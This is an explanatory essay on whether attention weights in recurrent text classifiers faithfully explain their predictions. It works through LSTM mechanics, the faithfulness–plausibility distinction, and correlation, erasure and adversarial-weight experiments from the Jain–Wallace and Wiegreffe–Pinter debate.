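# Faithfulness of attention as explanation in recurrent networks, and regularisation methods that improve it

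## How attention works in a recurrent classifier, and what a faithful explanation is

A text classifier assigns a text to a category, for example a film review to "positive" or "negative". In the second half of the 2010s, many of these classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which process a text word by word and carry a memory from each word to the next. Researchers often added a component called attention, which gives every position in the text a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights summing to 1. The classifier then makes its prediction from the weighted sum of what the network computed at each position.

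Each word has one weight, so it is easy to shade the heavily weighted words in the text. The resulting heatmap looks like a list of the reasons for the prediction. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to the model, but notes that researchers disagree about whether this amounts to an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, at least in recurrent networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what one wants from an explanation, and that Jain and Wallace's experiments had separated the weights from the model that produces them.

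Both papers study nearly the same small model, and the argument turns on how its parts fit together.

### From words to hidden states

A sentiment classifier should label the sentence "what a waste" as negative. The model first looks up each word's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the word (300 numbers in the experiments in *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020)). The embeddings of the three words are e_1, e_2 and e_3. The word "waste" has the same embedding in every sentence, so e_3 contains nothing about the words around it.

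The embeddings then go through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network with a memory cell c_t that it updates at every word. Leaving out some details, the update is

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The vector z_t is the candidate content for the current word. The output h_t is the hidden state, the vector that the network produces at that word's position. The remaining three vectors, f_t, i_t and o_t, are gates, whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains them in plain terms: the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory survives (confusingly, a high value means keeping), and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory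 shows up in the output. The network computes each gate from the current embedding and the previous hidden state. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) gives a fuller version in which the gates also depend on the memory cell, but this makes no difference to what follows.

Depending on the gate values, a state can mostly reflect its own word or mostly reflect earlier words. Suppose that one entry of the memory is 0.9 after "what a", and that the candidate for "waste" is −0.8. With a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.05, the new value is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.815, so processing "waste" has barely changed the memory. If the two gate values are swapped, the new value is −0.715, which comes almost entirely from the candidate for "waste". Which of these happens depends on what the network learned in training.

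Applying the update repeatedly from an empty memory makes this more visible. For the third word it gives

c_3 = i_3 ⊙ z_3 + f_3 ⊙ i_2 ⊙ z_2 + f_3 ⊙ f_2 ⊙ i_1 ⊙ z_1

so the memory at "waste" is a weighted sum over all the words so far, and "waste" itself contributes only the first term. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, took this view of the LSTM seriously. In a standard LSTM each z_t also depends on the previous hidden state. They removed that dependence, so that each term's content came from one word alone, and found that the gating by itself performed as well as a full LSTM in most settings. An LSTM is therefore already doing something like attention before the attention component comes into play, and no heatmap displays these inner weights.

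Most of the classifiers in the debate are bidirectional. One LSTM runs from left to right and another from right to left, and the model joins their outputs at each position into a single hidden state h_t. The right-to-left network processes "waste" and "a" before it reaches "what". So h_1, the hidden state at "what", can contain a lot of information about "waste", and training on sentiment labels alone doesn't require it to contain much about "what".

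### From hidden states to a prediction

Attention now gives each hidden state a score u_t. There are two common formulas. Additive attention computes

u_t = vᵀ tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q)

and scaled dot-product attention computes

u_t = (h_t · q) / √m

where m is the number of entries in h_t. The vector v and the matrices W_1 and W_2 hold parameters that the model learns. The vector q is the query, which stands for whatever the model is looking for.

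The additive formula comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) used the state of the network writing the translation as the query, so the weights changed with every output word. In *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) tried both an unscaled dot product and a formula of the additive type. A classifier with a single input text has no second sentence to supply a query, so q is either a learned parameter that is the same for every text or absent from the formula, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Tutek and Šnajder find a fixed query unintuitive, since different texts presumably call for different information, but report that fixed and text-dependent queries worked equally well.

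A softmax turns the scores into weights:

α_t = exp(u_t) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

Say the scores for "what", "a" and "waste" are 0, 0.69 and 1.95. Their exponentials are about 1, 2 and 7, so the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The model then forms the summary vector

s = Σ_t α_t h_t

which here is 0.1 h_1 + 0.2 h_2 + 0.7 h_3, and a linear classifier with weight vector w and constant b turns it into the probability of the positive class:

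ŷ = σ(w · s + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w · h_t is −0.2, 0.1 and −3 for the three words and b is zero, the sum is −0.02 + 0.02 − 2.1 = −2.1, and the predicted probability of "positive" is about 0.11. The model classifies the sentence as negative, with 70% of its attention at "waste".

Jain and Wallace report that the two scoring formulas generally gave comparable results. However, the dot-product version can be sensitive to the query's starting values. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, it settled on uniform weights every time until they changed the query's random initialisation. A flat heatmap from such a model reflects poor initialisation and does not show that the words were equally important.

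### The inference behind a heatmap

Somebody who looks at the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and concludes that the model said "negative" because of "waste" is reasoning in three steps:

1. The weight α_t is large, so the hidden state h_t matters to the prediction.
2. The hidden state h_t stands for word t.
3. So word t matters to the prediction.

We can infer a hidden state's influence from its attention weight almost directly, because the summary vector contains h_t in proportion to α_t. But position t adds the product of α_t and w · h_t to the final score, so a heavily weighted state adds little if w · h_t is near zero. If w · h_t is about the same at every position, redistributing the weight barely changes the score, which is how a model can keep its prediction when someone replaces its attention weights.

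Whether h_t stands for word t is disputed, and no equation in the model guarantees that it does. The attention weight applies to a vector, but the heatmap shades a word, and only a shared position number links the two. Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem arises because people present the weights as if they belonged to the original input, when the network assigns them to hidden states that may depend on all the words. Bastings and Filippova make the same complaint more generally. Attention describes one point in the computation, and by that point the representations may already have mixed in information from other inputs.

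In the paper that introduced the attention mechanism, Bahdanau and colleagues first say that a weight reflects the importance of the hidden state at a position. A few pages later, they say that a plot of the weights shows which positions in the source sentence were considered more important, which is a different claim. They treated the two as nearly the same because recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better, so they expected each hidden state to hold information about the whole sentence with a strong focus on the words around its own position. Even so, a hidden state would describe several neighbouring words, and nobody had measured how narrow the focus was. Translation also allowed a rough check that sentiment classification does not, since anyone who knows English and French can see whether the weights connect words that translate each other.

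The assumption has some basis. Wiegreffe and Pinter remark that the input word typically has a noticeable effect on an LSTM's hidden state, and this seems a reasonable default. But the hidden state can still mostly encode other information.

For comparison, Jain and Wallace included a model in which the disputed step holds by construction. It replaces the LSTM with a simple transformation of each embedding separately, so h_3 depends only on "waste". If attention weights agree with word importance in that model but not in the LSTM, the likely cause is the mixing of words in the LSTM's hidden states.

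### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation such as "because of waste" can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes these two standards, which earlier work had often conflated.

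An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce sensible justifications for a classifier's decisions, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier computed. Similarly, a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind in this case, worse than one that is obviously wrong.

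An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a classifier separates hockey posts from baseball posts by the e-mail address of one prolific hockey fan. An explanation that highlights the address is faithful, and a developer would be very glad to have it, but most readers would think it silly because an address is not a reason to call a post hockey-related. This is why Bastings and Filippova hold that developers should care about faithfulness first. Developers want to understand and perhaps repair the model, which need not agree with human intuition. Faithfulness alone is not enough, though, because people must also be able to understand the explanation. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues point out in *Is Attention Explanation?* that without this requirement, the most faithful explanation would be the black-box model itself.

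The two standards are easy to confuse, even for people who know the difference. Tutek and Šnajder first describe a faithful measure as one that represents the true reasoning behind a decision. To make this more precise, they then imagine an oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant ones as a human reader would, and they call attention faithful if it puts most of its weight on the relevant words. By that definition, the model with the e-mail address could never have a faithful explanation. The definition describes plausibility, and their experiments are easier to interpret using their first description.

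### Why researchers test faithfulness indirectly

We cannot directly observe a model's reasoning and compare it with a heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Human annotations of the important words do not help, because they record what a model ought to use, and a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

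Whether explanations help people do a job is also a misleading test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights don't show how the model made its predictions.

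Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by working out what would follow if it were, then checking whether that holds. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests, each open to question.

The erasure test assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If an explanation ranks "waste" highest, deleting that word should change the prediction, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. Two measures generalise this test. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output changes when the top-ranked words are deleted, and sufficiency is how well those words alone reproduce the output. The independence assumption is false for a phrase like "not bad", because each word's contribution depends on the other.

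Other tests assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method then fails if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's attempts to find different heatmaps for the same prediction in this category. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Taken literally, this assumption cannot be right, because one hockey classifier could depend on "puck" and another on "goalie", and they might still agree on every post in a test set.

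A failed test therefore counts against an explanation only to the extent that the test's assumption holds for the model being tested. Failures are also easy to find, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and so will disagree with the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, is unproductive, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. That seems the right question for attention in an LSTM, since how much information about a word its hidden state retains is also a matter of degree.

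### The texts and the two distances

Studies in this literature often use the same six English datasets, each with two possible labels. Jain and Wallace prepared these and several other datasets in 2019. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same training and test splits, as did Tutek and Šnajder. The two medical tasks use discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of electronic health records. Lengths are averages in tokens, which are roughly words.

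| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Length in Jain and Wallace | Length in Tutek and Šnajder | Training texts per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Negative or positive sentence | 19 | 17 | 3,034 / 3,321 |
| IMDB | Negative or positive film review | 179 | 234 | 12,500 / 12,500 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 31 | 30,000 / 30,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Post about baseball or hockey | 115 | 164 | 716 / 710 |
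| Diabetes (MIMIC) | No diabetes code or diabetes code | 1,858 | 1,700 | 6,381 / 1,353 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | Acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 1,927 | 1,847 / 3,251 |

The two papers report different lengths for what should be the same texts. Their vocabulary sizes also differ (13,916 distinct words for IMDB in one paper, 41,919 in the other), so the two groups probably processed the raw text differently, and small differences between their results should not be given much importance. The range of lengths matters more, because uniform attention gives each word of an average SST sentence about 5% of the weight and each word of an average Anemia summary about 0.05%. The base model, a bidirectional LSTM with attention and no added penalty, does well on all six datasets. Jain and Wallace report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, from 0.79 on Diabetes to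 0.96 on AG News.

Many of the experiments change the attention weights and watch the prediction, so they need one measure of how far the prediction moved and another of how far the weights moved. For predictions the usual choice is total variation distance (TVD):

TVD(ŷ_1, ŷ_2) = ½ Σ_i |ŷ_1i − ŷ_2i|

where i runs over the classes. If the model gives the two classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) before the change and (0.6, 0.4) after it, the distance is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. With two classes this is simply how much probability has moved from one to the other. It runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 1.

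For attention weights the usual choice is Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two, ᾱ = (α_1 + α_2)/2:

JSD(α_1, α_2) = ½ KL(α_1 ‖ ᾱ) + ½ KL(α_2 ‖ ᾱ)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i), and i runs over the words. In a text of two words, moving the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.06, and moving them to (0.1, 0.9) instead gives 0.37. Moving all the weight from one word to the other gives ln 2, about 0.693, which is the maximum for a text of any length. A divergence of 0.6 between two heatmaps therefore means that they overlap very little.

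The divergence does not depend on what the words mean. Moving all the weight from "waste" to "terrible" produces the same 0.693 as moving it from "waste" to "of", although "terrible" still gives a reader a good reason for a bad review. Tutek and Šnajder had this problem when they trained models to imitate a classifier's predictions with different attention. Without knowing which explanations were plausible for a dataset, they could not tell whether a high divergence meant the model had found another good explanation or a bad one.

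## Whether attention agrees with other measures of word importance

One way to check an attention heatmap is to measure each word's importance by another method and compare the rankings. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should correlate with measures whose meaning is clearer, such as how much deleting a word changes the prediction. The correlation was weak in the recurrent classifier but much stronger in a classifier whose encoder, the part that turns embeddings into hidden states, handles each word separately. Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to give different predictions, which needs a separate test.

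### Gradients, deletions and Kendall's τ

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Each word enters the model as a vector with a 1 in that word's slot and 0 everywhere else. Jain and Wallace took the derivative of the prediction with respect to that 1 and dropped the sign:

g_t = |∂ŷ / ∂x_t|

where x_t is the entry for the word at position t. Changing a word would normally change the attention weights too, so they blocked that route and held the weights at the values that the heatmap displays. The result is how much the prediction would move if the word changed slightly while keeping the same attention. This is a sensible thing to compare with a heatmap, but it leaves out any influence a word has by altering the weights themselves.

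The other measure, leave-one-out, is the total variation distance between the model's original prediction and its prediction when the word is deleted and the whole model is rerun with nothing held fixed.

To compare either measure with attention, they used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the words. Take every possible pair of words. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same word higher and discordant if they disagree. For n words without ties, with C concordant and D discordant pairs,

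τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two measures rank the words identically, −1 when the rankings are reversed, and 0 when they agree on the order of exactly half the pairs. The share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of them.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | what | a | total | waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
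| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The four words form six pairs. Attention and the gradient order only "what" and "total" differently, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Attention and leave-one-out order the three pairs that include "waste" the same way and the other three differently, so τ is 0. Yet both measures make "waste" by far the most important word, and they differ only on the order of words whose deletion has little effect.

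Jain and Wallace calculated τ for every test text, and each cell below gives the two class means for a dataset. The Twitter task, which the earlier table of datasets left out, is to recognise tweets that mention a bad reaction to a drug. "BiLSTM" is the bidirectional LSTM, and the "per-word encoder" transforms each embedding separately.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, per-word encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
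|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |

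On baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients in a BiLSTM with an F1 score of 0.94 ranked about 54% of word pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With an encoder that processes each word separately, Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was at least 0.65 on every dataset. That encoder's attention also agreed better with leave-one-out scores, with a τ about 0.375 higher on average than the BiLSTM's.

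Statistical significance is a poor guide to how closely the measures agree. The correlation was significant for every Anemia and Diabetes summary but for only about half of the SST sentences, although the average correlations were similar. In a text of 2,000 words, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant.

### Why the contrast points at the encoder

Both models use the same attention formula, the same kind of final classifier and the same texts, which suggests that the gap comes from the BiLSTM mixing information between words rather than from attention itself.

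The algebra makes the reason fairly clear. With the weights held fixed, the derivative of the final score with respect to word t is

Σ_k α_k w · ∂h_k/∂x_t

In the per-word encoder, only h_t depends on word t, so the sum reduces to α_t w · ∂h_t/∂x_t, and the attention weight is a factor of the gradient. In the BiLSTM, any of the terms can be nonzero, so a word with almost no attention at its own position may still have a large gradient because it affects heavily weighted hidden states at other positions.

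Deletion works similarly. In the per-word encoder, deleting word t leaves the other hidden states and their attention scores untouched, and the remaining weights simply grow to fill the gap. If S is the weighted sum of the w · h_k, its change is

α_t/(1 − α_t) × (S − w · h_t)

which again grows with α_t. Deleting a word from the BiLSTM's input changes the other hidden states as well, so no such formula holds.

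Some of the agreement in the per-word encoder therefore follows from the arithmetic, so the high figures don't show that attention identifies important words independently. The BiLSTM's figures show how much the link between weights and words weakens when the encoder mixes information from different words.

### Removing attention weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether a large attention weight indicates an important word. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that a large weight indicates a hidden state that matters to the prediction. They did not test whether that state represents the word at its position.

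Their erasure test sets one or more attention weights to zero, scales up the rest so that they sum to 1 again, and reruns the final classification step. Without the rescaling, the summary vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

In the "what a waste" example, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the values of w · h_t are −0.2, 0.1 and −3. Zeroing the weight at "waste" and renormalising leaves weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and a score of 0, so the probability of "positive" rises from 0.11 to 0.5. If the LSTM had spread information about "waste" into the other hidden states, the values might instead be −2.5, −2.8 and −3, and the same erasure would raise the probability only from about 0.05 to about 0.06. The heatmap is the same in both cases, but in the second, removing the state with 70% of the attention barely changes the prediction.

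Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, six designs on each of four datasets: Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, IMDB reviews with ten possible ratings (a different collection from Jain and Wallace's), and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. Three designs had a single layer of attention over all the words. The other three were hierarchical, with one layer of attention over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and for these the test applied only to the sentence weights. Each group of three had one design with a recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder (which mixes each item only with close neighbours), and one with no encoder.

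In the recurrent hierarchical models, Serrano and Smith found that zeroing the largest attention weight changed the predicted class for 9.2% of texts on Yahoo Answers, 14.4% on IMDB, 10.3% on Amazon and 10.4% on Yelp. Zeroing a different weight at random changed it for 1.8% to 5.4%. The sentence with the largest weight is therefore usually more influential than a random one, but zeroing that weight leaves the prediction unchanged roughly nine times in ten. Serrano and Smith found this startling because these models typically spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences.

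Redundancy may be part of the reason. If several sentences each identify a question as being about sports, removing one of them changes nothing, and that isn't much of a mark against attention. They therefore went on to remove weights one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. They compared four orders:

- largest attention weight first
- largest gradient first, meaning the weight whose increase would most raise the probability of the predicted class
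- largest product of weight and gradient first
- random order

Removal in order of attention often changed the decision in fewer steps than removal in random order, but removal in gradient order took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, gradient order took fewer steps than attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where gradient order took fewer steps outnumbered those where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

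The gradient's advantage did not extend to the first removal. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the state with the largest gradient changed the decision less often than removing the state with the largest attention weight. Removing the state with the largest product changed it more often than removing the state with the largest attention weight in every model. This makes sense because a heatmap shows α_t but not w · h_t.

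The encoder made a large difference here too. In recurrent models with one layer of attention over words, a remarkably high share of the weights had to be removed before the decision changed, even though the texts often ran to hundreds of words and most weights were tiny. The convolutional versions needed far fewer removals, and the versions without an encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, at most 12.4% of the Amazon texts required removing more than half the weights, regardless of the order of removal. In these models attention was generally as good a guide as the gradient, or better, though the product of the two often changed the decision with fewer removals than either. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in hierarchical models, probably because a document has few sentences and a sentence's neighbours make up much of it.

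Serrano and Smith concluded that the recurrent encoder spreads the information needed for a decision across many hidden states. If anything, their figures understate how resistant the decisions were to removing hidden states, because they excluded texts whose predicted class did not change even after they removed every state.

### Whether agreement is a fair test

A low correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are a good measure of importance. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither of their measures was ground truth. Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the comparison still assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. She adds that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this experiment, though they rejected Jain and Wallace's others.

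Both measures have known weaknesses. Deleting a word can leave nonsensical text unlike anything in the model's training data. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to a word, which is impossible in real text. More elaborate saliency methods, which score the importance of each part of the input, are not obviously more reliable. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment on image classifiers in which most of the methods produced very similar pictures for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels.

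Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether saliency methods even agree with one another. They used Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, which mixes words through several layers of attention instead of recurrence. They applied five methods. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of a text. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT, so some agreement within these pairs is guaranteed. LIME has no such relative, which makes it the most useful comparison for attention:

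| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the five methods | BiLSTM: LIME with the other four | DistilBERT: LIME with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.20–0.25 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.07–0.11 |
| SST | 0.11–0.14 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.05–0.29 |
| MNLI | 0.20–0.25 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Quora | 0.01–0.10 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.00–0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22–0.32 | 0.16–0.27 | 0.06–0.15 |

The figures are mean values of τ. The last three tasks involve pairs of sentences, and the goal is to predict whether one follows from the other (MNLI and SNLI) or whether two questions are duplicates (Quora).

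Neely and colleagues ask why attention should have to correlate with methods that don't correlate with each other. The question is reasonable for DistilBERT, where even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, two approximations of the same quantity, had a correlation of at most 0.18. It is also reasonable for sentence pairs, since attention agreed with the other methods on SNLI about as well as LIME did. But for a BiLSTM that classifies single texts, the setting where the debate began, LIME agreed with the other methods far better than attention did.

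That conclusion depends on numbers that may not be stable. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, used the same type of BiLSTM and found a τ between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients of only 0.28 on IMDB and 0.35 on SST, where Neely and colleagues had found 0.73 and 0.87. The two groups used different pretrained embeddings and different samples of test texts, but it isn't clear that these differences explain so large a gap. Jukić and colleagues suspect that the mixing of words in hidden states makes gradient-based methods less reliable, as well as attention. Training penalties that reduce the mixing did raise the agreement between saliency methods. If Jukić and colleagues are right, a low τ between attention and another measure in a BiLSTM is partly due to flaws in the other measure.

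Another objection to the correlation coefficient is that it can be low even when two methods agree on which words matter, because it also counts the order of the unimportant words. In "what a total waste", τ between attention and leave-one-out was 0 because three unimportant words came in a different order. Jukić and colleagues give a more extreme example, a seven-word sentence for which τ is −0.43 because two methods both give "great" nearly all the importance but rank the other six words in opposite orders. Neely and colleagues found the same problem in real output from DistilBERT. For one SST sentence, the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ between methods was 0.01.

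Because τ gives every word pair equal weight, it is badly suited to detecting agreement on a few decisive words, especially in long texts. If attention and gradients rank the same five words highest in a Diabetes summary of 1,858 words, that settles about 0.5% of the pairs, and the order of the other 1,853 words determines nearly all of τ. On Diabetes, τ with gradients was lower for patients with the diabetes code (0.38) than for those without it (0.47), although Jain and Wallace thought that attention and the other measures agreed better on this dataset because a few words clearly indicate the disease.

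Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that noise from irrelevant words weakens attention's correlation with the other measures. They replied that such noise should also weaken the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, but in the BiLSTM those two generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. They also replied that noise should have lowered the correlations in the per-word encoder, and it didn't. I think this second reply is weaker than it looks. In the per-word encoder, the attention weight is a factor in both gradients and leave-one-out, so even the irrelevant words tend to fall into the same order. Nothing similar keeps them in order in the BiLSTM, so noise could lower τ there without lowering it in the per-word encoder.

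Jukić and colleagues propose replacing τ with Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order. In their seven-word example, r is 0.99. Across their datasets and models, r was consistently higher than τ, for example 0.60 compared with 0.28 for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on IMDB. The higher values aren't necessarily more accurate, because one very large score can dominate r. Two methods that give the same word a very high score may therefore appear to agree on all the words. Comparing only the top few words would suit readers of heatmaps better, but Jain and Wallace saw no obvious way to decide how many words to include, and Neely and colleagues report that later attempts had mixed results.

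More fundamentally, researchers disagree about whether a single correct ranking exists. Jukić and colleagues hold that one trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt this, asking which of two contradictory words is more important. Their doubt seems justified, because "important" can mean different things. In a review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word might change nothing, while deleting both would reverse the prediction. A method that scores single deletions and one that divides credit between words could then rank the two words differently, and each could be accurate about what it measures.

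Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using agreement to evaluate attention. They suggest trying several explanation methods and checking which ones match human intuition for the task, alongside separate diagnostic tests. The check against intuition measures plausibility, so it cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Serrano and Smith's removal experiment is stronger evidence than agreement because it doesn't require gradients to be faithful. If researchers can change the decision by removing fewer hidden states than are needed when removing them in order of attention, then the attention order did not identify the smallest set, regardless of how they found the smaller one.

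Neely and colleagues also plan to build artificial data with a known correct ranking, which would test faithfulness directly. Other researchers have already planted trigger words in training texts so that they know which words a model should depend on. Jukić and colleagues point out that this gives the true importance of the planted words only.

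## Whether different attention weights can give the same prediction

The low correlations with gradients and deletions were half of Jain and Wallace's case. The other half compares the learned attention weights with other weights put in their place:

1. If the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
2. In a BiLSTM, very different weights often produce nearly the same prediction.
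3. So the attention weights do not explain the prediction.

Jain and Wallace open with a film review containing the words "what a waste of time". The classifier gives it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap highlights "waste". They construct attention weights that highlight "was" instead, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and get 0.01 again. Someone who saw only the second heatmap would think the model classified the review as negative because of "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible, so it is misleading to present either heatmap as the reason for the prediction.

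Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to how Jain and Wallace produced the alternative weights and to the assumption that a good explanation must be the only one.

### Shuffling the learned weights

Jain and Wallace's simpler experiment is a permutation test. For each test text, they first ran the model to get its hidden states, attention weights and prediction. They then randomly shuffled the weights across positions, reran only the final classification step with the same hidden states, and measured how far the prediction moved, using total variation distance (TVD). They did this 100 times per text and took the median. For the film review, the median change was 0.006.

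Jain and Wallace plotted each text's median change in prediction against its largest attention weight, because shuffling weights that are nearly equal can't change much. Texts where one word has most of the attention are more revealing, because a reader would take that word as the explanation. In many of these texts, shuffling the weights still had little effect on the prediction.

Diabetes was an exception, because shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot when the classifier predicted that a patient had the disease. Jain and Wallace again suspect that this is because a few words clearly indicate diabetes, and the predicted probability would drop if those words lost their attention. Summaries of patients without diabetes have no such words, and shuffling had much less effect on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out another exception in Jain and Wallace's results, a question-answering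 task built from CNN news articles. The model has to pick the right name out of an article, and random shuffling did not easily preserve its answers.

### Searching for the most different weights

Random shuffles show what usually happens when the weights change. Jain and Wallace also wanted to know how different the weights could get before the prediction moved. For each text they searched for k sets of adversarial weights α^(1), …, α^(k) that

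maximise Σ_i JSD(α^(i), α̂) + 1/(k(k−1)) Σ_{i<j} JSD(α^(i), α^(j))

subject to TVD(ŷ(x, α^(i)), ŷ(x, α̂)) ≤ ε for every i

where α̂ is the learned distribution and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. The first sum pushes the new weights away from the learned ones, and the second pushes them away from each other. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for text classification. It was 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up. In practice, they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, then reported the largest divergence among the candidates that had stayed within it.

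The two versions of "what a waste" from the erasure example show when such a search can succeed. If the values of w · h_t are −0.2, 0.1 and −3, "waste" must keep between 64% and 74% of the attention for the prediction to stay within the tolerance, so the heatmap cannot change much. If they are −2.5, −2.8 and −3, moving all the attention to "a" changes the probability of "positive" only from 0.052 to 0.057, although the new weights have a divergence of 0.42 from the learned ones.

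In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum for many texts, so the two heatmaps barely overlapped. Attention was only slightly harder to manipulate in texts with one dominant word. Diabetes was again the exception, with low divergences for patients with the disease and high divergences for those without it.

The tolerance is looser than it looks because these classifiers are often very confident. For the review with a probability of 0.01, any probability from 0 to 0.02 is acceptable. That range includes every score below about −3.9, so an alternative heatmap can pass even if it makes the score far more negative than it was originally.

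### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the method because a trained component computes the attention weights from the hidden states, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and adjusted them separately for each text. They never showed that any single model would produce all these alternative weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter deny that the alternatives are equally plausible explanations. Jain and Wallace concede that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under their model's own attention component. According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that manipulating the weights is meaningless because the resulting model no longer counts as a trained model.

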